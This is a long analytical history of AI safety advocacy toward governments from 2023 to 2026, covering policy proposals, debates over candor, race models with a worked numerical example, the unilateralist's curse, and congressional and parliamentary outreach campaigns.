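*12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser 2023), published on 17 April 2023, a month before Sam Altman testified in the Senate, lists measures that Muehlhauser thought would reduce the risk of extinction. He recalled writing two years earlier that it was hard to know which policy goals would help, but said that much had changed since and that many people had been asking him for ideas. He didn't say who they were, so they may have included funders and colleagues as well as officials. Wasil was more specific, recalling that many of the congressional staff he met wanted to see draft legislation.

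Three of Muehlhauser's ideas concerned hardware. The government would require security features on advanced chips, track the chips and license large clusters of them, and create a way to shut clusters down quickly. Four ideas would subject frontier models to licensing, strong protection against theft, safety tests that included an independent audit, and export controls. Two would provide public money for alignment research and defensive information security. The remaining three would let companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, require them to report certain incidents, and clarify their liability for harm.

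He explicitly justified four of the twelve items as ways to limit the "proliferation" of dangerous models, using a term from arms control. Much of the list would have been familiar to a security official.

Muehlhauser left subsidies for American chipmaking and AI research off his list. He had weakly favored them a year earlier, but now leaned against them because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner. He also left out new international institutions. He thought the world needed global regulation but had not seen a proposal for such institutions that he expected to be both feasible and effective, whereas MIRI would later make an international halt its main goal. He preferred that the United States act first and then persuade others, as it had done with its October 2022 controls on chip exports. But he agreed with MIRI that being able to slow AI down during the most dangerous period mattered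 more than slowing it down immediately, and his twelfth idea was an off switch for data centers.

The post's caveats are almost as long as its ideas. Muehlhauser wrote that none of the proposals had received enough scrutiny or was detailed enough to put into law, that any of them might do more harm than good, and that the post wasn't meant to convince anyone. He disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares, and wrote that the opinions were his own. A day later he added that he thought the United States generally regulated too much, but that ambitious rules were justified when half the surveyed experts on a technology saw a reasonable chance that it would turn out extremely badly.

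The post suggests that demand from others pushed at least one important funder to publish goals before he felt ready, while he still considered them tentative. It is better evidence of motive than most of the later strategy statements because he wrote it during the events and was open about its weaknesses.

### Whether silence left the framing to companies

One reason for engaging was that officials who got no proposals from AI safety organizations could ask the companies instead. The Future of Life Institute states this reason bluntly on a later campaign page, where it complains that policymakers face "a barrage of industry lobbyists". The statements from 2023 are less direct.

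In a September 2023 interview, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Tegmark said that people had been anxious about AI but afraid of being called Luddites. He said his key goal for the pause letter was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and that he had never expected an immediate pause. He also said that politicians should listen to voters instead of lobbyists, who he thought were using an overhyped rivalry with China to derail regulation. He believed the Chinese Communist Party was terrified that a Chinese company would build a superintelligence and overthrow it.

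A month later Tegmark told the senators at the forum on innovation that the companies were racing to build the most powerful systems possible at the expense of safety, and that "this is what 'innovation' means to them". By that definition, any safety requirement looks like an obstacle to innovation. Tegmark defined innovation as new ideas that make life better, which made safety part of the goal. He cited the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which he blamed on weak oversight. The United States authorized no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years afterwards, so in his view lax regulation had harmed the industry far more than strict regulation would have.

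Also in October, Leahy and Alfour complained that AI companies cited the safety field's views to counter anyone who wanted to stop. They said they had been told many times that most people in the field disagreed with them.

All three statements came after the open letters, the first Senate hearings and the founding of the British taskforce. They show people resisting the companies' framing once the debate had begun, but none says that an organization broke its silence for that purpose. Ian Hogarth's April essay had objected to private companies making decisions for everyone, but that complaint was about their power rather than their framing. These examples are too few to show how common the reason was in 2023. The reason also fits CAIS poorly, since the most prominent signatories of its statement ran the companies whose framing the organizations supposedly wanted to counter.

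### The dispute over honesty

The October 2023 quarrel began with responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that such a policy states what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point the developer would have to stop until those protections improve. Anthropic had just adopted one. METR, then part of Paul Christiano's center, thought widespread adoption would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe but expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

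In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour attacked supporters of these scaling policies. They wrote that in a saner world all progress toward AGI would already have stopped, and that unless it stopped there was more than a 10 percent chance that everyone would die. They claimed that many people in the field believed this too, but endorsed scaling policies in public because they would lose influence if they called for a stop. Leahy and Alfour considered it lying to hide a belief when doing so would predictably mislead others. They accused Christiano of "the loudest silence", and argued that each person who kept quiet made it harder for others to speak.

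Their essay is the clearest statement that candor is a duty. They wrote that a person should be honest even if honesty seemed likely to increase the chance of doom. They also argued from consequences, predicting that strategic silence would do more harm than the people practicing it expected, that junior people would copy it, and that open agreement among leading organizations would gain more time than any scaling policy.

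Christiano answered that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views, and pointed to a post he had written the week before, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). It said that an immediate pause would be the safest course in an ideal world. But he considered the current risk low enough for a company or country to continue if it had a good enough plan for detecting danger and reacting to it. He feared that a pause in the West alone might push development into countries with laxer rules, and that development would speed up after the pause because chipmakers would have kept working. He thought a very good scaling policy might cut the risk tenfold, but that this would still leave a lot of risk and a competent state would regulate at once.

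Christiano did hold part of the belief that Leahy and Alfour attributed to him, and he said so publicly, but he disagreed with them about what followed from it. Accusing someone of lying can't settle that kind of disagreement, because honest people can prefer a worldwide halt and still differ over what to support when one isn't available.

A popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same point with an analogy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because it could pass, and she is dishonest only if she hides her real preference. Another reader complained that the most upvoted comment addressed the essay's rhetoric rather than the important question it raised. Holden Karnofsky, who had spent months promoting scaling policies, wrote in *We're not ready* that several people had asked him to say openly whether he favored a pause. Before answering, he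 disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. The pressure for candor did get some people to state their views more fully, whether or not it was fair to call them liars.

### How open people in government should be

*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* followed in November 2023 and discussed the subject in more depth. It is a dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Olivia Jimenez, who had worked at Conjecture and then moved to Washington. Both thought Leahy and Alfour had raised an important issue but disliked how they had done it. Habryka said Conjecture had once pressed him to delete comments critical of OpenAI to protect Conjecture's private diplomacy, although Jimenez had heard a somewhat different version.

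Jimenez used to share Conjecture's anger but had become more sympathetic to people in government. The argument that AI could take over is long, and many steps separate it from any particular policy. In a short meeting, she was often tempted to mention extinction briefly and then move to a true point her listener would grasp faster, such as misuse by terrorists and foreign adversaries, or AI that could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks within a few years. But she worried that this misled people about what she considered most important. She also worried that advisers, who tended to say AI offered great benefits and great risks, didn't sound as if they thought everyone might die. An official could put "catastrophic risk" in a press release without taking a 10 percent chance of catastrophe seriously.

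Habryka sympathized with people who found the subject hard to explain, but objected to people who concealed their views and connections. His example was Jason Matheny of RAND, who was asked at his Senate hearing in March 2023 how much risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said he didn't know, and recommended testing, audits and oversight of computing supply chains whether AGI was near or far. Habryka considered this evasive. But nobody else can show that Matheny did know, and it was reasonable to be unsure of the date. Stuart Russell also declined to give the Senate a date for AGI that summer, but he described the danger at length, whereas the senators couldn't tell from Matheny's answer whether he was worried.

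Both speakers disliked it when people in Washington asked friends to play down their links to effective altruism. Habryka warned that the public might react with something like McCarthyism if it discovered a close-knit group with a shared ideology and unexplained influence. Jimenez was more willing to excuse people who didn't volunteer their affiliations, since reporters often described the movement unfairly. But she thought people should answer truthfully if asked. She was glad that Politico had written about the funded fellows, and as far as she could tell, the coverage had so far done little to block anyone's work.

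Habryka also gave a history of the turn that differs from MIRI's. He said that for about five years, people in AI governance had been the loudest in urging others to avoid the press and say less about extinction, for fear of looking like clowns. Then FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, collapsed in a huge fraud. In his account, people then stopped deferring to the movement's cautious consensus and began to speak, which led to the pause letter, the TIME article, the CAIS statement and Hogarth's essay.

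MIRI's strategy documents don't mention FTX, but an organization would have little reason to disclose such an embarrassing motive. The timing can't separate the two explanations either, because FTX collapsed in November 2022, the same month ChatGPT came out. Habryka admitted that everything might have depended on ChatGPT and GPT-4, but he also recalled that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Demis Hassabis had helped win attention for the subject in 2015 without being ridiculed. Jimenez doubted that people could have warned loudly of extinction before ChatGPT without the backlash they feared.

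In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI sided with Leahy and Alfour on candor, but mostly for practical reasons. Its communications manager wrote that many other groups already used a diplomatic approach, which left a gap for a blunt one. The manager added that audiences were tired of political theater and that only the full message could motivate measures as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. MIRI accepted that some people might stop inviting it in the short term.

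Later defenses of bluntness rely more on evidence that it has worked. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* treats the response to a popular book on superintelligence as solid evidence that people are ready for frank warnings, and accuses the policy world of cowardice. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, from the book's companion site, If Anyone Builds It, is more modest. It claims no expertise in politics but insists that policy must be based on the real situation. People who choose to read a book about extinction are unusually willing to hear about it, so the book's reception is weak evidence of how a skeptical legislator would react.

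### Why some chose security officials

In its communications strategy, MIRI named policymakers and their staff as its main audience, followed by the advisers they rely on and the general public. It hoped to reach advisers who could think clearly and carefully about risk, "particularly those with experience in national security". It did not expect to win over most recognized AI experts and didn't think it needed to.

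Presumably, the reasoning was that an argument about a danger no existing system has demonstrated will seem more normal to defense planners than to machine learning researchers, who usually want experimental results before they believe a claim. Defense planners can't wait for a nuclear exchange to confirm a theory. Others in the field made the same comparison and placed ordinary policymakers somewhere between the two groups.

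Secrecy and speed, which MIRI's document doesn't mention, help explain why other people dealt with security officials. Some of the evidence that AI is dangerous, such as the details of Anthropic's biological tests, would be dangerous to publish, but officials with clearances can examine it. The executive branch can also act without new legislation, as President Biden did with his executive order. Wasil's meetings impressed on him how many ways a bill can fail in Congress.

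Convenience was another motive, at least for presenting AI as a security matter. One person who had interviewed policy staff while evaluating grants believed that many worried most about AI takeover but talked about biological weapons because officials would take that threat more seriously. This is only an impression, but it fits Jimenez's description of her own meetings and Amodei's advice to the Senate to approach the long-term danger through nearer ones.

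These advantages also carry risks. Security officials are good at imagining disasters partly because their job is to imagine enemies, and many of them see new technology as a contest between great powers. The secrecy that lets them study a dangerous capability also lets them develop one without telling anybody, and they could acquire AI as quickly as they could restrain it. Even in November 2023, Jimenez had not entirely given up the old caution. She disliked asking people to stay quiet to avoid embarrassing the field, but she leaned toward thinking, without being sure, that it was good to ask for silence when speaking might lead governments to speed up AI.

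## When speaking about AGI does less harm than silence

Whether Olivia Jimenez was right to keep some of the old caution depends mainly on how likely officials were to notice AGI anyway, and on whether hearing about it from people worried about safety changed what they did next. Formal argument can show how much the answer depends on each factor, but it can't supply the probabilities.

### Attention as a hazard

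*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information. The danger can come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to facts or ideas that are already known. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and people who worry publicly about one of them help narrow the search.

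Before 2023, AGI was mostly a hazard of this kind. The field had published its arguments in books and on public websites, where any defense ministry could read them. Repeating them to officials could still be risky, because discussion can make an idea more salient even when it is already public. Bostrom suggested the amount of "buzz" around an idea as a rough index of how promising it is.

Bostrom cataloged harms but did not try to estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of openness. He wrote that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing. He also warned that clumsy efforts to keep an idea secret can backfire, because an adversary who notices somebody is hiding it may conclude it is valuable. If the danger comes from partial information, he thought the remedy might be to provide more.

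Many people in the field feared that audiences would take in only part of their message. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023) imagined someone trying to persuade a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The first claim is easier to understand and has to come first. The friend may absorb only that claim and rush to help the right country build AI before the wrong one does. Karnofsky said he had seen something like this happen in several significant cases, which he didn't describe, and he worried most about national security officials. He wanted communicators to explain that AI could harm the people who build it, in which case building it first would not protect them.

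### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the feared race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* measures enmity, and when it equals 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

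If no team knows its own skill or its rivals' skill, each settles on a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1, where *μ* is the highest possible skill, *e* is the enmity between teams and *n* is the number of teams. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, safety is one half and the race ends in disaster half the time. Adding a third team raises the risk of disaster to two-thirds, while halving the enmity between the original two eliminates the risk.

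In the same two-team race, the risk rises from one half to two-thirds when teams learn about skill, whether each team learns only its own skill or the skill of both teams. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

That result concerns secrecy about how close each team is to success, so it does not support keeping governments in the dark about AGI. Every team in the model already knows that the prize is enormous and that cutting corners is dangerous. Telling a new government about AGI is more like adding a team. Convincing a government that a disaster would be terrible has the opposite effect, because it works like reducing enmity. Suppose a government values winning at 10 and both defeat and disaster at 0, so that *e* is 1. If someone persuades it that disaster is really worth −10, defeat lies halfway between the best and worst outcomes,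 and *e* falls to one half.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examined how bad a disaster a government would have to imagine before it stopped racing. In their model two states each choose to race toward superintelligence (AI far better than people at virtually all economically relevant work) or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone. For evenly matched states in a winner-take-all contest, with fairly low uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

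- Both states race if they think a catastrophe would cost less than about 1.6 times what winning is worth.
- Both pause, whatever the other does, if they put the cost above about 8.9 times.
- Between those figures they may both race or both pause, depending on how far they trust each other.

If the winner's advantage is 30 percent smaller, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. So an official may still choose to race after a briefing convinces them that AI could cause a catastrophe about as bad as winning would be good. The model also assumes that both states know how bad a catastrophe would be, when the point of talking to officials is to change what they believe about it. Roussel and colleagues say a better model should include differing beliefs, among other things. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence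 until scientists agree it is safe.

The way people talk about AI may also help to start a race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examines the risks of race rhetoric and of a real race, including weaker safety and a greater chance of conflict, and explores ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge later published an anthology against the same picture of AI as a zero-sum contest, which was evidently still popular.

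### A worked example

None of these models includes an organization deciding whether to speak, but a small example can. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any study. The outcome is worth 0 if the government pays no attention to AGI, +10 if it pays attention and takes safety seriously, and −10 if it pays attention but merely races. A government that notices AGI without help has a 0.2 chance of taking safety seriously. If an AI safety organization speaks to it, it is certain to pay attention, and that chance rises to 0.4. Let *g* be the chance that the government notices AGI if the organization stays silent.

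Speaking is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10, or −2. If the government notices AGI without help, the outcome is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10, or −6. This happens with probability *g*, so silence is worth −6*g*. Speaking is therefore the better choice only when *g* is above 1/3. If hardly any official has thought about AGI and *g* is 0.1, silence is worth −0.6, but if *g* is 0.9, it is worth −5.4. Speaking and silence are both losses because even a well-briefed government in this example is more likely to race than to take safety seriously.

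The value of speaking minus the value of silence is 4 − 6(1 − *g*). The 4 is the benefit of better framing, which raises the value of an attentive government from −6 to −2. The 6(1 − *g*) is the expected harm of alerting a government that might never have noticed. As *g* rises from 0.1 to 0.9, that harm falls from 5.4 to 0.6, so salience removes most of it. But if the organization can't improve the government's view, the 4 disappears and speaking is never better than silence. The two are equal only when the government is certain to notice. The fact that officials already know about AGI is therefore not enough reason to talk to them.

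The organization could also wait, and speak only if the government notices. If it could improve the framing just as much later, waiting would be worth −2*g*, which is better than speaking at once whenever *g* is below 1. Speaking first makes sense only if waiting would reduce how much the organization can improve the framing, as it would if there is a limited policy window. Some people in the field argued in 2023 that officials' first steps would be hard to redirect later, and that the field's influence might already be at its peak. Suppose waiting halves the improvement, so the chance of a safety-minded government rises only to 0.3. Waiting is then worth −4*g*.

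| Chance of noticing anyway (*g*) | Stay silent | Speak at once | Wait, then speak if the government notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 | −2 | −0.4 |
| 1/3 | −2 | −2 | −1.3 |
| 0.5 | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.9 | −5.4 | −2 | −3.6 |

With these numbers, waiting is always better than permanent silence, and it is better than speaking at once while *g* is below 0.5. If waiting cuts the improvement to a quarter, speaking at once is better from *g* = 0.4. Siméon Campos's advice of December 2022 was close to this policy. The example makes his advice and the discretion norm look more reasonable than later critics allowed. But waiting works only if someone has a message ready when officials start to pay attention, and in late 2022 the field had not agreed on one.

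### Where the example is too simple

By the spring of 2023 most officials had presumably heard of ChatGPT, but a person can worry about chatbots and school essays without thinking of AGI as a source of military power. The danger lies in officials noticing AGI's military potential. If they had a 0.9 chance of noticing chatbots but only a 0.2 chance of noticing AGI's strategic value, silence was still the better choice in the example, scoring −1.2 against −2 for speaking. Polls and interviews would estimate the true figure better than any model. The harm also may not grow in proportion to attention, since a curious minister does little harm and a secret program could do a great deal.

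Governments also watch each other. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival notices when one government pays attention, and that the organization cannot brief the rival, so the rival's attention is worth −6. The value of speaking then falls to −5 and that of silence to −9*g*, which raises the break-even point from 1/3 to 5/9. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this adjustment, because adding a competitor makes the race more dangerous in most of the cases it considers. The example leaves out the possibility that a safety-minded government might persuade its rival to be careful too.

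The most doubtful number is the 0.4, because speakers can make the framing worse. If a clumsy warning lowers the chance of a safety-minded government from 0.2 to 0.1, speaking is worth −8, and silence is better even when the government is certain to notice. This could easily happen. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the usual case for a national race assumes, among other things, that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage and that some rival is racing or soon will be. A vivid account of AGI's power can persuade an official of the first assumption. Dario Amodei's advice to the Senate to maintain America's lead made the second easier to believe, although his testimony was mostly about danger.

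But the government's view may also get worse if safety organizations stay silent, because other people will be talking to it. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, the biggest technology companies went on to promote the race with China in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. This suggests that it was reasonable to worry about leaving the framing to industry. If officials who hear only from companies have a 0.1 chance of taking safety seriously, silence is worth −8*g* and speaking becomes the better choice once *g* passes 1/4.

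### When one organization decides for everyone

The example so far has had one speaker, but in reality dozens of people could have gone to a government about AGI, and any one of them could have ended the silence for the rest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed why this is a problem even if everyone involved wants only the common good. Each person estimates the value of a step and takes it if the estimate is positive. Estimates contain errors, so whoever acts is likely to be the person who overestimated it most.

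If each estimate is wrong by a random amount, the probability that at least one of *N* people takes a harmful step is 1 − *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>, where *V* is the step's true value and *F* gives the probability that an error falls below a given size. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person then has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one person does so rises to about half with four people and 82 percent with ten.

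Their example of Joseph Rotblat is close to the AGI case. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realized that uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he decided to tell nobody. Other physicists had made similar observations, and plausibly some of them had kept quiet for the same reason. After war broke out, Rotblat decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb, confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic program. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively, and he left the Manhattan Project.

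Silence about AGI was fragile in the same way, and fear of what others might say made it more fragile. An organization that thinks *g* is only 0.1 would rather stay silent. But suppose it learns that ten other groups each have a 10 percent chance of approaching the government, and it expects none of them to improve the government's view. The chance that the government will notice is now about 69 percent and silence is worth −4.1, so the organization should speak first. If all eleven groups reason this way, they all speak, even though each would have preferred that they all stay silent.

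Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people share their reasoning, vote, or defer to existing laws and customs. They also suggested that someone who can't consult the others require a larger expected benefit before acting. The discretion norm was a custom people could defer to, though the most cautious members of a group can also be wrong. The Center for AI Safety sounded people out early about its extinction statement, which was a little like consultation, but people who disagreed could only decline to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't need anyone else's agreement for his article in TIME.

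Bostrom and colleagues conceded that their principle does badly on historical cases. For example, most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against his leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, bases its case mainly on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the result depends on people naively trusting their own judgment. A careful person would reason that her choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others' inaction is evidence against acting. In one version with 15 people whose impressions are right 75 percent of the time, someone with a favorable impression should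 act only about 15 percent of the time. Even so, a majority vote reduces mistakes much faster.

The curse is a stronger argument for caution before the spring of 2023 than after it. Once the pause letter and the TIME article had reached the White House briefing room, another group could not undo that attention by staying silent. Later speakers could still do harm by arguing badly, but they were much less able to give the secret away.

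### If AGI came late

Speaking early could also use up credibility that the field would need later. Bostrom observed that able scholars avoid subjects that attract cranks because they fear for their reputations. In 2023 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the opposite worry, that AI safety organizations had been too successful too soon. Its author thought AGI was probably more than ten years away. In that case, by 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and some of its ordinary harms but nothing close to extinction. The scientists and politicians who had warned of it would look foolish just as the most dangerous period was beginning and governments needed to act together.

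A commenter replied that even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033 and people would sense that more was coming, so few would accuse the field of crying wolf. The post's author called this a strong counterargument and thought it plausible or likely. Another commenter expected that impressive and apparently harmless systems would instead make people less willing to believe in the danger.

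So far the first commenter looks right about AI's progress. By December 2026 it would have been hard to present the warnings of 2023 as a fuss about a technology that had stalled. The second commenter's scenario is harder to rule out, because people can be impressed by a technology and use it every day, yet still doubt that it could cause a catastrophe.

The post mainly advised telling people that nobody knew when AI capable of causing extinction would arrive, and that it might well take more than a decade. It did not call the outreach a mistake. When Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified in July 2023, they were about as careful as the post advised, but Senator Blumenthal still misunderstood them.

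## Reports from private meetings with legislators and their staff

The Senate published a transcript of Bengio's exchange with Blumenthal, but most of the field's contact with governments left no such record. Outsiders know about it mainly through accounts by people who asked for the meetings and thought they went well. Akash Wasil's account is the most detailed from 2023, when nobody was sure how officials would react.

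### Wasil's two months in Congress

In March 2023 Wasil began working on policy at CAIS, where he helped answer a federal agency's request for comments on AI accountability. He was outlining a licensing system for frontier AI and wondered what policymakers would think of it. Few of the AI governance specialists he asked could tell him, because the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer.

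In the dialogue by Akash and hath, Wasil recalls consulting 10 to 20 specialists before going to Washington. Most thought that talking to Congress was important and neglected but weren't sure he should do it. Several encouraged him, and one fairly prominent person told him explicitly not to go. CAIS approved the trip, though the idea was his. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg had recommended roughly this kind of consultation for such decisions, but rumors still spread that he had acted alone. He later wished he had circulated a document listing his reasons, the people he had consulted and the risks he knew of.

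Wasil had done little policy work before. He read books about Congress, rehearsed with policymakers he already knew and practiced in lower-stakes meetings. Then he sent a short mass email to staff who handled technology policy. It said who he was and what CAIS did, and mentioned that he was preparing comments for the agency. So many replied that he held about 50 to 70 meetings in May and June. Most were with legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. He doubted he could have gotten as many meetings on any other subject.

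He usually opened by saying that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, then outlined his ideas for regulation and stopped for questions. Some staffers wanted to hear more about extinction, while others asked about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many asked basic questions, such as what a large language model was. Many also asked for draft legislation, which he didn't have. He could instead send them the CAIS comments, which ran to more than 20 pages.

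Wasil had expected people to scoff at the idea that AI could end the world, but most didn't. Some told him they were already worried about something like Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films. But their concern seldom led to plans. Many were glad somebody else was thinking about the problem and didn't expect their own member of Congress to take it up. In about 10 percent of offices, staff said their member was very interested and was considering introducing a bill or playing a large part in someone else's. Wasil found about four staffers, one Republican and three Democrats, who he judged both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance legislation. That amounted to between 6 and 8 percent of his meetings. He thought finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved.

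Wasil told officials about his worries about superintelligence and losing control of AI, but he included them in a longer list of dangers and rarely made them his main point. He later wished he had emphasized them more. He also complained that the AI safety community in Washington discouraged him and his peers from being direct, a culture he found surprisingly strong. Meeting officials evidently did not always mean telling them about AGI. CSET's staff had met with them years earlier without doing so, and Wasil did so only partly. The calm reception he describes was therefore mostly a response to a talk about global security, with the stranger parts of the argument in the background.

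A reader who had tried similar work in Washington in 2018 doubted that Wasil had met the right people. Committees and their chairs decide which bills advance in Congress, and Wasil had not mentioned them. The reader argued that the least powerful members are the easiest to reach, and that their staff are good at making visitors feel heard. Wasil agreed that committees were extremely important for passing any particular bill. But he had never claimed to have advanced one, and his figures are modest enough to suggest that he wasn't exaggerating.

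### The Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings

Wasil introduced many of his most sympathetic contacts to Thomas Larsen, who was starting the Center for AI Policy, and he helped draft the center's legislation. The center began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none with political experience. *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk* introduces two of its later staff, Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus, who had by then met more than 50 congressional staffers and were working on a model bill.

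By the spring of 2025 the center had held 406 meetings, according to a funding appeal by Green-Lowe, who had become executive director. He wrote that it met with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. But 406 meetings in just under two years is only about 50 a quarter, and Congress has 535 voting members. Either few offices had anyone responsible for AI policy, or the center was holding meetings much more often by the end.

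Green-Lowe was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks. The center spoke to them fairly openly about biological weapons, AI that rapidly improves itself and people gradually losing power to machines. To meet new staff, it also held panels on softer topics, such as AI and music or AI and education, expecting that a close look at any part of the subject would bring up some of the dangers.

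The center published its model bill in April 2024, which gave it an answer to the request that had caught Wasil unprepared. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to undergo safety audits and let a new government office block any model that had not been adequately audited, but it never became law. Three congressional offices accepted the center's edits to their own bills, none of which passed either. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because doing so would breach Washington etiquette. Outsiders can more easily check the three press releases in which offices quoted the center's support for their legislation.

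He conceded that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with a junior staffer, because humoring them is easier than offending them. But he argued that his center had done much better than that, because legislative directors and committee lawyers regularly came to it for advice. This may be true, but he was writing to donors and warned that the center would close within 30 days without more money. It has since closed. The field's traditional funders had stopped paying for the meetings despite the congressional interest he described.

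### ControlAI asks for signatures

From late 2024, staff at ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, briefed members of the UK Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They then asked each member to support a short public statement, which made the legislators' interest easier to check. The staff had no contacts in Parliament, so they wrote to strangers and followed up persistently.

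García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimated that 80 to 85 percent of the lawmakers she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of chatbots. She advised against opening with the unsupported claim that AI could cause extinction, because a stranger from a nonprofit would then have to prove it. Instead, she quoted the CAIS statement and gave them the list of signatories. She also quoted Peter Kyle's Munich speech, where he said that losing control of AGI would be catastrophic. She avoided jargon, including the term "AGI", when she explained the danger herself.

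One in three of the lawmakers she had met by May 2025 signed. People still quote that figure, often alongside later totals that count different things:

| Date | Meetings or people briefed | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 70 British lawmakers | About 1 in 3 of them |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings, 126 of them with lawmakers in person | Over 100 |
| May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 |
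| August 2026 | Over 400 lawmakers in four countries | Over 125 British and over 30 Canadian |

The February figures are from García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* and count briefings she delivered herself, usually with a colleague. Her remaining 14 first briefings were with staff alone. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 150 British parliamentarians, so either colleagues briefed some without her or the total is slightly imprecise. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, the organization's founder, Andrea Miotti, gives a figure of more than 200, which seems to include other countries. The August totals are from ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*.

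lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that 48.5 percent of politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met its staff signed on. Dividing the campaign's 125 signatures by its 160 meetings gives a rate of nearly four in five, which is too high because many lawmakers signed without a briefing. At 48.5 percent, the meetings produced at most about 80 signatures, leaving 45 or so from elsewhere. Emails from constituents account for perhaps 5 to 10 of those. García Martínez recalled that the first supporters were the hardest to get, and that after 40 or 50 the campaign began to spread from one parliamentarian to another. This would be expected if many were willing to speak but nobody wanted to go first.

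Supporters of the statement also committed to less than the totals suggest, because someone who thought extinction very unlikely could honestly sign all of it. It opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. A lawmaker can accept that they said this without agreeing with them. The statement then says that specialized AI boosts growth, innovation and public services. Its strongest claim is that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and its last sentence urges the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised.

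lgonza compared the campaign with eight others that had sought support from British politicians or voters. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year with roughly three people working on Parliament. A campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union had gained about 87 in its first year, and one for a climate and nature bill about 45 a year. The comparison shows that ControlAI recruited quickly, but the campaigns asked for very different things, from adding a name to a parliamentary motion to backing specific legislation. lgonza and a co-author decided which requests were demanding. They belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some of its staff helped found, which they disclosed.

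### Alfour's charge of avoidance

These briefings followed Alfour's plan. In his February 2026 essay, he used them to argue that the Overton window had been an excuse. He described politics as getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and then giving them something to do. In his experience, persuasion was the easiest step, because lawmakers who understood that AI might kill everyone already wanted to stay alive. So he saw little reason for policy groups to worry about seeming respectable.

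Alfour called this habit "the Spectre", meaning the field's tendency, with no single person behind it, to keep finding clever and defensible projects that did not involve telling anyone about extinction. He said experts had warned ControlAI that politicians could not hear about extinction, and that 112 signatures had proved them wrong. He admitted that ControlAI had once done something similar, running short campaigns on subjects such as deepfakes to start raising money.

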